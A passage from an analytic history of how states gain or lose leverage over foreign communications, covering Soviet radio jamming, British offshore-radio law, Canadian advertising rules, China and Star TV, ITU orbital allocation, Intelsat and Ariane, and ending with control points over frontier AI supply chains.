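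A jammer works only where its noise arrives about as strongly as the programme does, so a country as large as the Soviet Union needed many of them. The *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (September 1986) reported 13 long-range centres and 81 local ones, with a total power of about 40,000 kilowatts. The long-range centres covered about 30 per cent of Soviet territory. Each local centre covered one city out to 30 kilometres at most, and beyond that the jamming quickly weakened. Together, the centres covered areas where 100 to 130 million people lived, less than half the population, and the jamming did not work equally well everywhere.

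British experts estimated that jamming cost $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments together spent on the broadcasts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere*. They were outsiders estimating a secret budget, but Parta also concludes that jamming cost considerably more than broadcasting. Western stations responded by building more and stronger transmitters, according to AIB (2020), a trade association of international broadcasters.

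Parta's audience figures come from interviews with more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad between 1972 and 1990, which a computer model projected onto the whole population. The travellers were not typical, and the interviewers worked for a research unit of Radio Liberty and its sister station, Radio Free Europe. But surveys inside Russia in the early 1990s gave broadly similar results, so the estimates are probably not far off. They suggest that Western radio reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in an average week. After jamming resumed in 1980, half the listeners in one sample tuned in less often and for shorter periods, but the weekly audience was back to its 1980 level by 1984.

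Radio Liberty suffered most from jamming. Its weekly audience rose from 10 per cent of adults in 1988 to 16.8 per cent in the second half of 1989, after the jamming had stopped. Some of that rise must be due to the politics of 1989 and some to listeners who switched from other Western stations.

Better domestic media may have done as much as jamming to reduce the audience for Western stations in the Soviet Union. Between 1985 and 1986 their combined weekly audience fell from 25.6 to 18.9 per cent. All of them were still being jammed, but Soviet newspapers and television were becoming livelier. Party officials had thought of this remedy long before. The CPSU Central Committee's *Measures to Vigorously Counteract Hostile Radio Propaganda Directed at the Soviet Population* (1960) notes that Moscow's evening news reached the Siberian city of Chita at one in the morning, whereas VOA's Russian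 programme arrived at ten at night. It proposes hourly news for the east and the conversion of some powerful jammers into ordinary transmitters.

The same officials thought that jamming had influenced what the foreign stations broadcast. In September 1959 the Soviet Union switched from jamming all of VOA's broadcasts to jamming only those it considered hostile. It did the same with the BBC in March 1960. Stations that broadcast milder programmes were therefore jammed less. At first the jammers blocked no more than 3 to 5 per cent of VOA's output, and the officials found VOA's tone benevolent, "even ingratiating". The BBC cut its hours and dropped its broadcasts in Soviet languages other than Russian, which the officials connected with the end of full jamming.

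If they were right, the Soviet Union had got a foreign broadcaster to censor itself. But they had an interest in crediting their own policy, and Khrushchev visited the United States that same month, September 1959, when both sides were being polite. VOA's mild tone lasted about half a year. In May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the jammers blocked 75 to 95 per cent of VOA's programmes.

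The Soviet government later tried to trade an end to the jamming for access to American audiences. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 its propaganda chief, Alexander Yakovlev, complained to Charles Wick, the head of the US Information Agency, that the Soviet Union had no way to broadcast to Americans. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs swapping radio broadcast rights with Soviet Union* reported that Wick then looked for American stations to carry Soviet programmes, expecting an end to the jamming of VOA in return. The Heritage Foundation suspected that Moscow wanted a concession for a step it might have to take anyway, and its *Escaping the Soviet Radio Trap* (1986) urged Washington to offer nothing.

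This suspicion was correct. Ligachev and Chebrikov had recommended ending the jamming of VOA and the BBC on 25 September, more than two weeks before the summit. An interagency committee steered Wick away from the talks, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987 and VOA in May. As the two men had proposed, it used some of the freed transmitters to jam Radio Liberty and Radio Free Europe. It shut down the rest of the network in November 1988, turning off between 2,000 and 2,500 devices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stop Jamming Radio Liberty 1st Time in 38 Years*.

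Western governments argued that jamming violated both telecommunications law and the free flow of information promised in the Helsinki accord of 1975. Soviet officials replied that they were protecting people from slander. But it is hard to see much cultural protection in the jamming, because Ligachev and Chebrikov conceded in private that VOA and the BBC tried "to adhere to an impartial approach", and they wanted to concentrate the jamming on stations like Radio Liberty, which told listeners most about their own country.

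### Offshore radio and its suppliers

In March 1964 a different sort of foreign station, Radio Caroline, began broadcasting pop music to Britain from a ship anchored off Essex, just outside British waters. The BBC played little pop, partly because of limits on how much recorded music it could use. The National Archives (2017) cites a poll finding that more than six million adults, out of 19 million within range, listened to Caroline in its first three weeks.

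The government could not easily board a foreign ship on the high seas. But the ship needed fuel, food, records, disc jockeys and above all advertisers, and most of these were on land in Britain. The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) based a common policy on this dependence. Each member would punish its own nationals for running an offshore station, and anyone on its territory for "acts of collaboration", which included repairs, transport, supplies and advertising. The agreement came into force in October 1967, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

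Britain had already passed the *Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, which made it a crime to carry food to a pirate radio ship, write a song for it, advertise on it or publish its programme times. British subjects could commit some of these offences on the high seas as well as at home. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. An advertisement counted as taking place wherever people received the broadcast, so a company could not escape liability by placing its order abroad.

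Most stations closed before the Act took effect at midnight on 14 August 1967. Caroline's two ships kept broadcasting until 3 March 1968, when money troubles forced them off the air, and they ended up impounded in Amsterdam. The loss of advertisers is the obvious explanation, though the BBC had also begun to compete. Its new pop service, Radio 1, opened on 30 September 1967 with several former pirate disc jockeys. One of them, Tony Blackburn, presented the first programme, as a colleague recalls in the BBC's *The final days of the pop pirates*.

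The law could not reach a Dutch supplier working from a Dutch port. The Netherlands tolerated offshore stations until its own ban came into force on 31 August 1974 (Harris 1977, *Broadcasting From The High Seas*). Caroline was back on the air in the 1970s. According to *Sinking the radio pirates*, a study of British policy from 1964 to 1991, governments first tried to control the ships by targeting activities inside Britain and later turned to enforcement at sea. The 1967 method worked well while the stations depended on British business, but less well once they found support elsewhere.

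Tony Benn, the minister responsible for radio, justified the ban by telling the Commons that a pirate station had helped to block a lightship's urgent report for about 30 minutes, and that the stations were stealing copyright music. Johnnie Walker, one of Caroline's disc jockeys, called the interference claims spin and said that the stations had offered royalties, which the record companies refused. *Financial control, blame avoidance and Radio Caroline* (2017) argues that the government also wanted to suppress a kind of music it associated with undesirable youth.

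Interference was a real concern, since stations cannot all choose their own frequencies. But making it an offence to publish a station's timetable did not protect lightships from interference, and Britain licensed no commercial radio on land until 1973. Ministers were defending the BBC's monopoly, whatever they thought of rock music. British listeners were better off than those facing Soviet jamming, because the state gave them a legal version of what they had lost.

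### Advertising revenue and quotas in Canada and Europe

Most Canadians live close enough to the border to receive American television, and cable companies brought it to many more. American border stations sold advertising time to Canadian businesses that wanted to reach them. By the mid-1970s these sales took about $10 million a year out of a Canadian television advertising total of $100 million, according to *Close the Loophole* (2024), a paper from the Canadian campaign group Friends.

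Canada changed its tax law instead of interfering with the signals. Under an amendment known as Bill C-58, in effect from 1976, a company could no longer deduct the cost of advertising on a foreign station if the advertisement was aimed mainly at Canadians. For a company taxed at 50 per cent, the after-tax cost of a $1,000 advertisement on a foreign station rose from $500 to $1,000, while the same advertisement on a Canadian station still cost $500.

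The Government of Canada's *An Economic Analysis of Bill C-58* (1983) quotes an estimate that American broadcasters lost C$16.3 million in net advertising revenue in 1978 and C$23.4 million in 1979. A Government of Canada (1987) evaluation put the tax rule's value to Canadian broadcasters at about $45 million. These figures are uncertain because another rule, simultaneous substitution, also raised Canadian revenue. It had cable companies show the Canadian station's signal whenever it and an American station carried the same programme. To separate the two effects, a Government of Canada (1990) study calculated the tax rule's contribution as a residual. Still, a substantial sum moved to Canadian broadcasters, and viewers did not lose any programmes.

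Fifteen border stations campaigned in response, and several members of Congress prepared a "mirror" law with the Reagan administration's support, as Multinational Monitor's *Canada And U.S.* (1981) reported. Congress passed one in 1984, denying American companies a tax deduction for advertising to Americans on stations in any country that had a rule like Canada's. Canada kept its rule. The American law could do Canada little harm because few American companies needed Canadian stations to reach Americans.

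The United States had more success with a related complaint when it had something Canada wanted. Canadian cable companies had long relayed American programmes without paying the copyright owners, a practice that *Canadian Signal Piracy Revisted in Light of United States Ratification* (2024) describes from the American industry's side. In the 1988 free trade agreement, Canada agreed to make the cable companies pay. The advertising rule survived these talks too.

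The tax rule eventually weakened because advertisers could bypass it online. Canada's tax authority decided in the 1990s that internet advertising was fully deductible, wherever the website's owner was. By 2022 internet advertising made up more than 70 per cent of Canadian advertising revenue, and 92 per cent of that went to foreign-owned sites and platforms, according to Friends' figures. The rule still exists, but it covers a shrinking part of the market it was meant to protect.

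Even at its best, the rule gave Canada no bargaining leverage. It moved money but did not change the American stations' programmes or terms. A Canadian embassy spokesman said its purpose was to develop small broadcasting companies in Canada, and by that standard it succeeded. American broadcasters rightly called it discrimination, but it restricted speech only mildly. The Canadian regulator's other idea, letting cable companies delete American commercials from the signal, interfered more directly with the stations' broadcasts, and the State Department protested.

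Canada also set quotas for Canadian content on its own stations. From 1971 AM radio stations had to give 30 per cent of their music time to Canadian recordings, and most television hours had to be Canadian. A 1989 European Community directive required member states to ensure, "where practicable", that channels gave most of their airtime to European works, not counting such things as news, sport, games and advertising.

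The case for quotas is partly economic. An American series has usually recovered its costs at home, so its owner can sell it abroad for a fraction of what a local series costs to make. A station that buys on price will choose the American series even if its viewers would prefer a local one. The objection is that the state is choosing what adults see and hear by the programme's nationality, and may be keeping better programmes off the schedule. Unlike jamming, Canadian and European quotas at least left viewers free to watch foreign channels by cable or satellite.

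The quotas seem to have had little effect on viewing. English-speaking Canadians kept watching mostly American drama, while French-speaking Quebec, under the same regulator, preferred its own series. Language probably explains more of that difference than the quota does. In Europe, official monitoring in the 2000s found that European works filled about three-fifths of the relevant hours on average, well above the target, so many channels would presumably have met it without being required to.

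A better argument for quotas is that they support domestic production, especially in music. A Canadian record costs a radio station no more to play than an American one, so the 1971 rule gave Canadian musicians airtime at almost no cost to stations. Television drama is expensive, so stations that must meet a quota in hours have a reason to fill it with cheap studio programmes or to show Canadian programmes when few people are watching. Subsidies and tax credits also supported Canadian production, so it is hard to say how much quotas added.

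For American studios, quotas mostly meant some lost sales. Washington objected strongly to the European directive and wanted the world trade talks of the early 1990s to open the audiovisual market. Europe refused to make commitments and kept its quotas. Its market was large enough that it could refuse, while Canada, which had much more to lose from a quarrel with the United States, could do so only on selected points.

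### China, Star TV and the BBC

China had the strongest hold on a foreign broadcaster, because Star TV wanted Chinese viewers more than Chinese officials wanted its programmes. Star, a Hong Kong company, broadcast five channels by satellite across Asia, including BBC news. In the summer of 1993 Rupert Murdoch bought a controlling interest in it for $525 million, according to the South China Morning Post. Star estimated that the number of Chinese households receiving it rose from 4.8 million in February 1993 to 30.3 million in November, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Satellite TV leaves mark on the developing world*.

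That September, in London, Murdoch said satellite television could challenge totalitarian regimes. In another speech he said, "Technology can get past the politicians and regulators." Brown writes in *Will Rupert's Eastern star turn to dust* that this incensed China's rulers. By November Beijing had banned individually owned satellite dishes and limited cable companies to satellite programmes made on the mainland. Taiwan Today links the ban both to Murdoch's remarks and to controversial programmes already reaching China.

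Many observers thought the ban could not work. "Once you open the door you cannot close it," said Godwin Chu, who had studied television's effects in China. Enforcement was patchy, and at least one shop would still arrange a dish for about $650. But Star's signal needed a dish at least 2.4 metres across, which was hard to hide. The ban could also work without removing every dish, as long as it kept Star off the cable networks and made the audience too uncertain to sell to advertisers. A specialist quoted by Taiwan Today took the ban to mean that China was "no longer a viable market" for foreign satellite television.

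On 17 April 1994 Star dropped the BBC from its northern beam, which covered China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Korea. The explanation at the time was commercial. The Independent's *Shifting Star of the East* presented the decision as a sign that Star needed revenue and that entertainment drew more viewers than news. The beam carried only five channels, and Star wanted one for films. Star was also in a dispute with the BBC, and Brown expected the BBC to be removed whatever the outcome.

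These reasons were real, but they do not fully explain the decision. According to The Independent's *Star struck*, Star kept the BBC on its southern beam, and the BBC extended its contract for the Indian subcontinent. The two beams are not fully comparable, however, because India was the BBC's biggest Asian audience. Murdoch later acknowledged that he had dropped the channel to please Beijing. Six months before the decision, he had praised satellite television as a force for freedom. Eyal pointed out the contrast at the time in *Look what happened in Asia*.

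All four questions about leverage have good answers in the Chinese case. Star changed its conduct, though its owner had publicly said he preferred the opposite. China was withholding access to a market that Star badly wanted. The leverage also lasted. BBC World, the BBC's international news channel, became available in China by satellite in January 2001, but only in some hotels and foreigners' homes. In July 2002 the authorities blocked it there too. An official said that some programmes had broken the rules, but did not specify which programmes or which rules, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China* (2002).

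This was also censorship, and its success as leverage makes that worse. Viewers lost a source of news that the government did not control. A Chinese official could have offered Canada's defence, that a country may protect its own culture and producers from richer foreign competitors, but that defence would suit a limit on imported films, and the channel that replaced the BBC showed films in Mandarin and English. Viewers in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Korea also lost the BBC because they shared the same beam.

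### Votes at the UN and UNESCO

Years before Star's launch, most governments had agreed that a foreign satellite broadcaster should need permission. The UN had debated the subject since 1972. On 10 December 1982 the General Assembly adopted a set of principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions, according to the UN's record of resolution 37/92. Western states voted against, as *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984) notes. The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) call on a state that plans a television service for viewers abroad to notify the receiving states, consult any that ask, and only then begin the service, on the basis of agreements.

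Supporters saw the resolution as a defence of sovereignty and cultural identity. Western states objected that prior consent would give every government a veto over what its citizens could watch. The principles would have done both, so the two sides could not agree. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and the states whose companies were best placed to build satellite television services had not accepted this one. When China acted against Star, it relied on its control over dishes and cable companies, which it would have had without any resolution.

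The campaign at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was broader. In the 1970s many newly independent states complained that four Western news agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the world's foreign news and reported mainly coups and disasters from poor countries. They asked for a "new world information and communication order". *Many Voices, One World*, the 1980 report of a UNESCO commission chaired by Seán MacBride, supported much of the complaint and also condemned censorship.

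Western journalists and governments feared that the new order would license reporters and officially approve state control of news. They had reason to, since some of the campaign's strongest supporters, including the Soviet Union, censored their own press. But the complaint about unequal coverage was still fair. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, depriving it of about a quarter of its budget, and Britain left a year later. Both had other grievances, including the agency's management. By the end of the decade, UNESCO had returned to calling for the free flow of information, along with practical help for media in poorer countries.

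The majority had very little that the news agencies needed. The agencies earned most of their money in rich countries, so a poor country that cancelled its subscription hurt its own newspapers more than it hurt Reuters. UNESCO, however, needed American dues. The governments that voted for the radio rules in Berlin in 1906 had had much more leverage because they controlled the coastal stations and ships that the rules covered. Poorer states also had somewhat more leverage in negotiations over satellites, because satellite owners needed other governments to respect their claims to orbital positions.

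The West had no more success when it held the majority. In December 1950 the UN General Assembly condemned jamming by 49 votes to 5 (Lehtoranta, *Jamming, or deliberate interference against radio broadcasting stations*), but the Soviet Union kept jamming for another 38 years.

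## What did rules and shared ownership give states that lacked satellites?

From the 1970s, poorer states used the ITU to seek a say in who could occupy the geostationary orbit. Western European governments, which had more money, bought shares in the American-led satellite system and then began building their own.

### Why latecomers opposed first-come registration

Geostationary satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and a dish pointed at one also picks up signals from a little to either side. Satellites that serve the same area on the same frequencies must therefore be a few degrees apart. Each country can also use only the part of the orbit above its horizon.

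Under the ITU's ordinary procedure, a government files the position, frequencies and coverage of a planned satellite. The ITU publishes the details, and governments with earlier filings can object if they expect interference. The newcomer must then reach agreement with them, perhaps by moving its satellite or reducing its power. Only governments can file, so a private operator needs one to file on its behalf.

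Under an ITU resolution, registering a satellite first gives no country "permanent priority", and states with registered satellites should make room for newcomers, especially developing countries. In practice, however, a newcomer has to design around the satellites already in orbit. Governments acknowledged in the ITU's *Resolution 170 (WRC-19)* (2019) that the first-come approach can sometimes prevent access altogether, and that developing countries negotiate at a disadvantage because they lack resources and expertise.

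An advantage of the rule is that positions go to those who are ready to use them. But a country that could not afford a satellite in 1970 might find the best positions gone by the time it could. According to Hudson, governments first put forward principles for sharing the orbit at a radio conference in 1963, and the ITU convention of 1982 called for "equitable access" that took account of developing countries' needs, though the phrase did not specify how to achieve this.

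### The Bogotá Declaration

Colombia made the most radical proposal when it told a UN General Assembly committee in 1975 that each country owned the stretch of orbit above it. Equatorial states met in Bogotá and adopted a joint declaration on 3 December 1976 (reprinted in JAXA's *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*, 1976). The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* lists eight signatories: Brazil, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire. The Denver Journal of International Law & Policy's *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* counts seven, with Brazil as an observer.

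The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was the obvious legal obstacle, because it bars states from appropriating outer space. The equatorial states replied that nobody had defined where outer space began, and that the orbit was a natural resource because it depended on the earth's gravity. The first point had some force, but the second had none, because the mass of the whole earth holds a satellite in place and Colombia's share of that mass is small.

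The signatories repeated their claim at the ITU's broadcasting-satellite conference of February 1977. They declared that the conference's decisions about their segments did not bind them, and that placing a satellite in those segments required their permission.

They had no way to enforce this. A cable company needed a beach and a telegraph office, but the owner of a satellite above Colombia needed nothing from Colombia unless it wanted Colombian customers. Gerry Oberst, a lawyer and regulatory columnist for the satellite trade press, judged that the world had not taken the declaration seriously. According to *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002), Colombia was by then asking for changes to the ITU's access rules instead, though it had not dropped the claim. An ITU conference record from 2015 shows 17 states, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, again refusing to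 recognise it.

### Reserving positions in advance

The 1977 conference tried a less confrontational remedy by dividing up the orbit before most countries could use it. It gave most countries in Europe and Africa five television channels each, and most in Asia and the Pacific at least four, with set frequencies and orbital positions. The Americas got a similar plan in 1983.

Very few countries used the orbital positions they received. The ITU's *Final Report* (1996), from a group reviewing access to the orbit, found that in 17 years governments and companies had built only four systems, with a total of 21 channels, to the plan's original specifications. They belonged to France, West Germany, Britain and Japan, which could probably have obtained positions without a plan.

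The plan failed commercially because it gave each country a satellite beam for its own territory. A satellite costs much the same whether it serves two million people or two hundred million, so a small country could rarely justify one. The planners had also designed for the weak receivers of 1977, which needed powerful and expensive satellites. By the late 1980s receivers had improved, and operators were broadcasting directly to homes across whole regions from cheaper satellites, using frequency bands originally intended for links between fixed stations. The group expected that by the end of 1996 only one of the original four systems would be running, with eight channels, compared with seven systems carrying 104 channels that had obtained changes to the plan.

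Developing states nevertheless wanted the same guarantee for ordinary communication satellites, which carry telephone calls and data. According to an ITU conference report, the aim was to "guarantee in practice for all countries equitable access". The conference met in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988, which Oberst (2000) calls extraordinarily contentious. The 1988 session reserved one orbital position for every ITU member, with frequencies for one national satellite. Existing systems kept their places, and the plan applied only in certain bands, so the satellite powers gave up fairly little.

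The 1996 review group found this plan very rigid and very difficult to apply to real systems. Figures attached to Resolution 170 show that between January 2009 and September 2019, governments made 15 requests to convert a reserved position into an actual assignment and 40 for additional national systems. In the same bands, they made 424 requests for additional systems reaching beyond their own territory, 103 of them from France. These were filings rather than satellites, and governments cancelled many of them. But they show which governments had the staff and commercial reasons to use a plan that its supporters had wanted for latecomers.

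A state could even lose the use of a reserved position through no action of its own. As other systems multiplied, interference built up around many of the broadcasting positions from the 1977 plan. Pham Viet's *Implementation of Resolution 559 (WRC-19)* (2022) reports that 45 governments applied to replace degraded positions. At the 2023 conference, 41 countries obtained new, usable positions, according to the ITU's *WRC-23 Results* (2024). Critical Communications Review (2023) attributes the earlier degradation partly to a lack of coordination, the same shortage of expertise that had made countries want a plan.

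Latecomers won better procedures, though the rules provide no money for a satellite. Under Resolution 170, a state with no assignment in the 1988 plan can once use a special procedure that requires the ITU to handle its request before others. If the owner of an existing network ignores a request to negotiate, and then a reminder, it loses the right to complain about interference from the newcomer.

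### Tonga rents out its filings

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people with no satellites, saw that the first-come rule could also work for a small state. On 23 March 1990 it registered claims to sixteen of the most valuable positions still vacant, from which satellites could link Asia and the Pacific. It planned to lease them to foreign operators through a company called Friendly Islands Satellite Communications, or Tongasat. The king's daughter, Princess Pilolevu, was the main shareholder, so the rent was not simply public revenue.

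Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, objected that Tonga was speculating. Tonga cut its claim to six positions but later expanded it again. In 2003 Tongasat moved Esiafi-1, an old satellite it had bought and renamed, to 70 degrees east, one of nine positions that Tonga had sought to use. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reported that doubters could see the satellite as a placeholder meant to stop the ITU from taking the position back.

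Tonga's critics had a point, because hoarding orbital positions keeps them from others who would use them, but larger states were doing the same thing. Filing was cheap, and governments reserved so many positions for "paper satellites", which existed only as filings, that by the mid-1990s the ITU's lists had at least one network at every degree of the orbit. A count of actual satellites in January 1996 showed many gaps. GlobaLex's *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space* uses Tongasat and two Iranian satellites as examples of this practice.

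Tonga could sell its standing as a government, which remained valuable after the best orbital positions had gone. De Selding (2023) reported in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network* that SpaceX filed a network of 29,988 satellites through Tonga in October 2023. But SpaceX could have gone to many other governments, which limits what Tonga can ask for. Like a country that registers foreign ships, Tonga earns a fee and has little influence over the business.

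### Intelsat under American management

Intelsat offered all states, including those without satellites, access to a "single global" commercial satellite system. States that invested would also share in its ownership, design and operation, including the supply of equipment. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in August 1964 under an interim agreement (text in FCDO, 1966).

The main investor in Intelsat was Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created to run satellite communications. Comsat began with a 61 per cent share, and the agreement guaranteed that this would not fall below 50.6 per cent however many countries joined. Each member's votes on the governing committee depended on its investment. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members, so Comsat could block anything but could not pass those decisions alone. It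 also managed the system and awarded the contracts. Abbott Washburn, who negotiated for the United States, recalled in an interview with COMSAT History that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States".

European governments had accepted these terms because only the United States could build and launch the satellites, but they had insisted that the agreement be temporary. This was a better bargain than the long cable concessions China and Japan had granted, because it set a date for renegotiating all the terms. Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969. A package of compromises from the Japanese and Australian delegations broke the deadlock in May 1970, and the new agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, after two-thirds of the interim members had accepted it, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite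 Organization* (1971). Those members also had to hold at least two-thirds of the investment, so the agreement needed American consent as well as broad support.

The new rules capped any member's vote on the board at 40 per cent. A measure could pass with the support of either four or more governors holding two-thirds of the voting shares, or all but three governors, whatever their shares. With 40 per cent, Comsat could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other governors to block the second. Every government also had one vote in an assembly, though the board kept control of investment and contracts. Comsat did not lose its management role at once. COMSAT (1974) describes a contract, required by the new agreement, under which the company still negotiated and placed Intelsat's contracts.

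Europeans also gained more of the manufacturing. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), firms outside the United States, mostly in Western Europe, did none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3 per cent on the second, 6 per cent on the third and between 28 and 37 per cent on the fourth. The CIA attributed the increase partly to the skills that European firms were gaining from work on a satellite of their own. Comsat may also have been trying to win goodwill during the negotiations.

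European states also gained permission to compete with Intelsat. The United States had opposed regional satellite systems because they could take traffic from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs. The members agreed to allow them if they were technically compatible with Intelsat and did it no "significant economic harm". The CIA attributed the change to pressure from Japan and several European states, above all the backers of Symphonie. Symphonie was still being designed, so even a planned satellite had helped to change American terms.

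### Symphonie's missing rocket

France and West Germany merged their separate satellite projects into Symphonie on 6 June 1967. According to AAAR (2014), France welcomed the German money and hoped to limit technical cooperation between Bonn and Washington. Belgium later took a 4 per cent share. By 1969 France was asking the United States for its reaction to a plan to use Symphonie for traffic with and within Africa. France argued that a "region" could include countries with a shared language and history.

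The project was slow and expensive. Its cost rose from $40 million in the 1967 plan to almost $130 million in 1970, partly because the two countries insisted on dividing contracts equally and had to keep reshuffling the work. The planned European rocket, Europa II, could carry no more than about 400 pounds, so the designers reduced the satellite's transmitting antennas from three to two. The satellite could relay two television channels, compared with twelve for the coming Intelsat IV.

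Europa II failed on its only flight in November 1971, and European governments later abandoned it, which left them with American rockets. In October 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, had already invited Europe to take part in the programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings, including the space shuttle. In October 1970 the United States had offered Europe assured launches in return for substantial participation, but would not promise to launch a communications satellite if Intelsat's assembly found against it.

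The meaning of "found against it" became very important. If 60 per cent of the assembly supported a European satellite and 40 per cent opposed it, neither side would have the two-thirds needed for a recommendation. On one reading, Intelsat would then have made no finding, so the American promise would hold. On the other, Europe's failure to persuade two-thirds would count as a negative finding, so the promise would lapse. In January 1971 the State Department chose the second reading. U. Alexis Johnson, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, assured Comsat's president that there was "only the remotest possibility" of two-thirds supporting a project that Washington opposed as harmful to Intelsat. In his covering note, Johnson said he had used the language Comsat's president had sent him, with slight revisions.

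Europeans had just won the right to regional satellites in the Intelsat talks. Under the American interpretation, the United States could still refuse to provide the rocket, whatever the treaty allowed.

Two American rockets launched the Symphonie satellites, intended as competitors to Intelsat, in December 1974 and August 1975. NASA's contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, so the satellites could not compete with Intelsat commercially.

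### Did the launch terms cause Ariane?

On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten European countries meeting in Brussels approved a new rocket, later named Ariane. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* calls the American terms for launching the French-German Symphonie satellites the impetus for the programme. ArianeGroup makes the rocket and has an interest in this account. France, West Germany and the United States agreed on the launches only through notes signed on 21 and 24 June 1974, almost a year after the Brussels decision, according to the State Department's *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974). But Europeans had known the general American position since 1970, so the late signature does not refute the claim.

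A stronger objection is that France wanted its own launcher long before it needed one for Symphonie. Paine's 1969 offer immediately raised French fears that joint work with NASA would crowd out a European rocket (Sebesta, 1995, *United States-European space cooperation in the post-Apollo programme*). In July 1970, before talks on the American offer had begun, France, West Germany and Belgium were the only governments willing to commit money to long-term studies for a larger rocket, Europa III. European engineers also argued that a rocket available in 1978 would have at least eight to ten years of work, because they expected the shuttle to take over routine satellite launches only in the late 1980s.

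But France could not easily pay for such a rocket alone, and its partners were more tempted by the American offer. A U.S. State Department paper from 1972 described West Germany as the most interested. *Memorandum From Robert M. Behr of the National Security Council Staff* reported that Secretary of State William Rogers saw the main political issue as Europe's insistence on guaranteed launches if it gave up its own rocket. The White House tried to make the offer easier to accept. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* directed that launch promises should no longer depend on a substantial European share in the shuttle. But the condition about Intelsat remained, and in October 1972 President Nixon announced a more restrictive launch policy.

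The Brussels decision was also a trade among Europeans. France got Ariane and agreed to pay more than 60 per cent of its cost; West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American shuttle; and Britain got a maritime communications satellite. Resentment over Symphonie does not fully explain that bargain. Most likely, France already wanted an independent rocket, and the American terms helped it persuade the others to share the cost. If the United States had guaranteed launches unconditionally, West Germany might well have refused to contribute.

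According to Sebesta, Paine warned a Senate committee in March 1970 that arbitrary limits on launches could push Europe towards independence "on political rather than simply technical or economic grounds". Johnson's letter shows that the American government preferred that Europe give up its launcher, but the government would not offer the firm promise that might have persuaded Europe to do so.

### What each route was worth

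Ariane first flew in December 1979, more than six years after ministers approved it, and in 1983 it launched a satellite for Intelsat itself. Europe could now put a commercial communications satellite into orbit without asking Washington, and the launch conditions of the early 1970s had lost most of their force. Ariane gave Europe continuity in the fullest sense, but it took ten governments, a great deal of French money and the experience of an earlier rocket that had failed. Europe later pursued the same kind of independence in navigation with its Galileo satellites.

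The ITU's reserved orbital positions gave poorer states a legal entitlement, but for most of them it only kept a place open until they could afford a satellite. By contrast, governments could enforce the 1906 radio convention's rule at once because it applied to ships and shore stations that already existed. The reserved positions were still worth more than the UN's 1982 broadcasting principles. The leading satellite states had voted against those principles, but they took part in the ITU's procedures and needed them to protect their own satellites.

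For most countries without satellites, the largest practical gain came from Intelsat. It grew from 19 members in 1964 to 109 in 1983, and it charged every user the same rate for the same kind of service. A small state had little voting power on the board, but it could build a ground station and telephone other continents without routing its calls through a former colonial power. Tonga's leases brought in money but no such service.

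The Intelsat renegotiation is the only clear case in which rules and shared ownership gave states without satellites bargaining leverage. The United States wanted to keep its guaranteed majority and its opposition to regional systems, but it gave up both because it needed other governments to accept a permanent agreement. The gains lasted, but the concession on regional systems had little commercial value until Europe had its own rocket.

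## Who can cut off access to frontier AI, and have they done so?

Europe escaped the American launch terms by building one rocket. A government that wanted the same independence in frontier AI would have to replace most of a supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the models that run on them. The United States and China dominate the end of that chain. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' joint share of frontier compute at about ninety per cent. They also cite a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models) come from these two countries.

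### The points of control

Neither country holds every part of the chain.

| Control point | Who mainly holds it | What governments have done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | American firms, led by Nvidia | The US has restricted sales to China since October 2022 |
| Lithography | ASML in the Netherlands | The Dutch government keeps the most advanced machines from China |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, then Samsung in South Korea | The US restricts what they may make for Chinese designers |
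| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the US | The US restricts sales to China |
| Cloud services | American firms, outside China | The US has limited renting to Chinese firms since November 2026 |
| Model weights | American and Chinese developers | The US adopted a control in January 2025, never enforced it and has now repealed it |
| Access to a running model | The same developers | The US cut off two models in June 2026 |

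The American government can restrict exports of chips made in Taiwan and South Korea. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American licence if it was made with American software or equipment.

Cutoffs take effect at very different speeds depending on what is cut off. A country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind over several years, but someone who queries a model on the developer's servers loses access as soon as the developer blocks the account.

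### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

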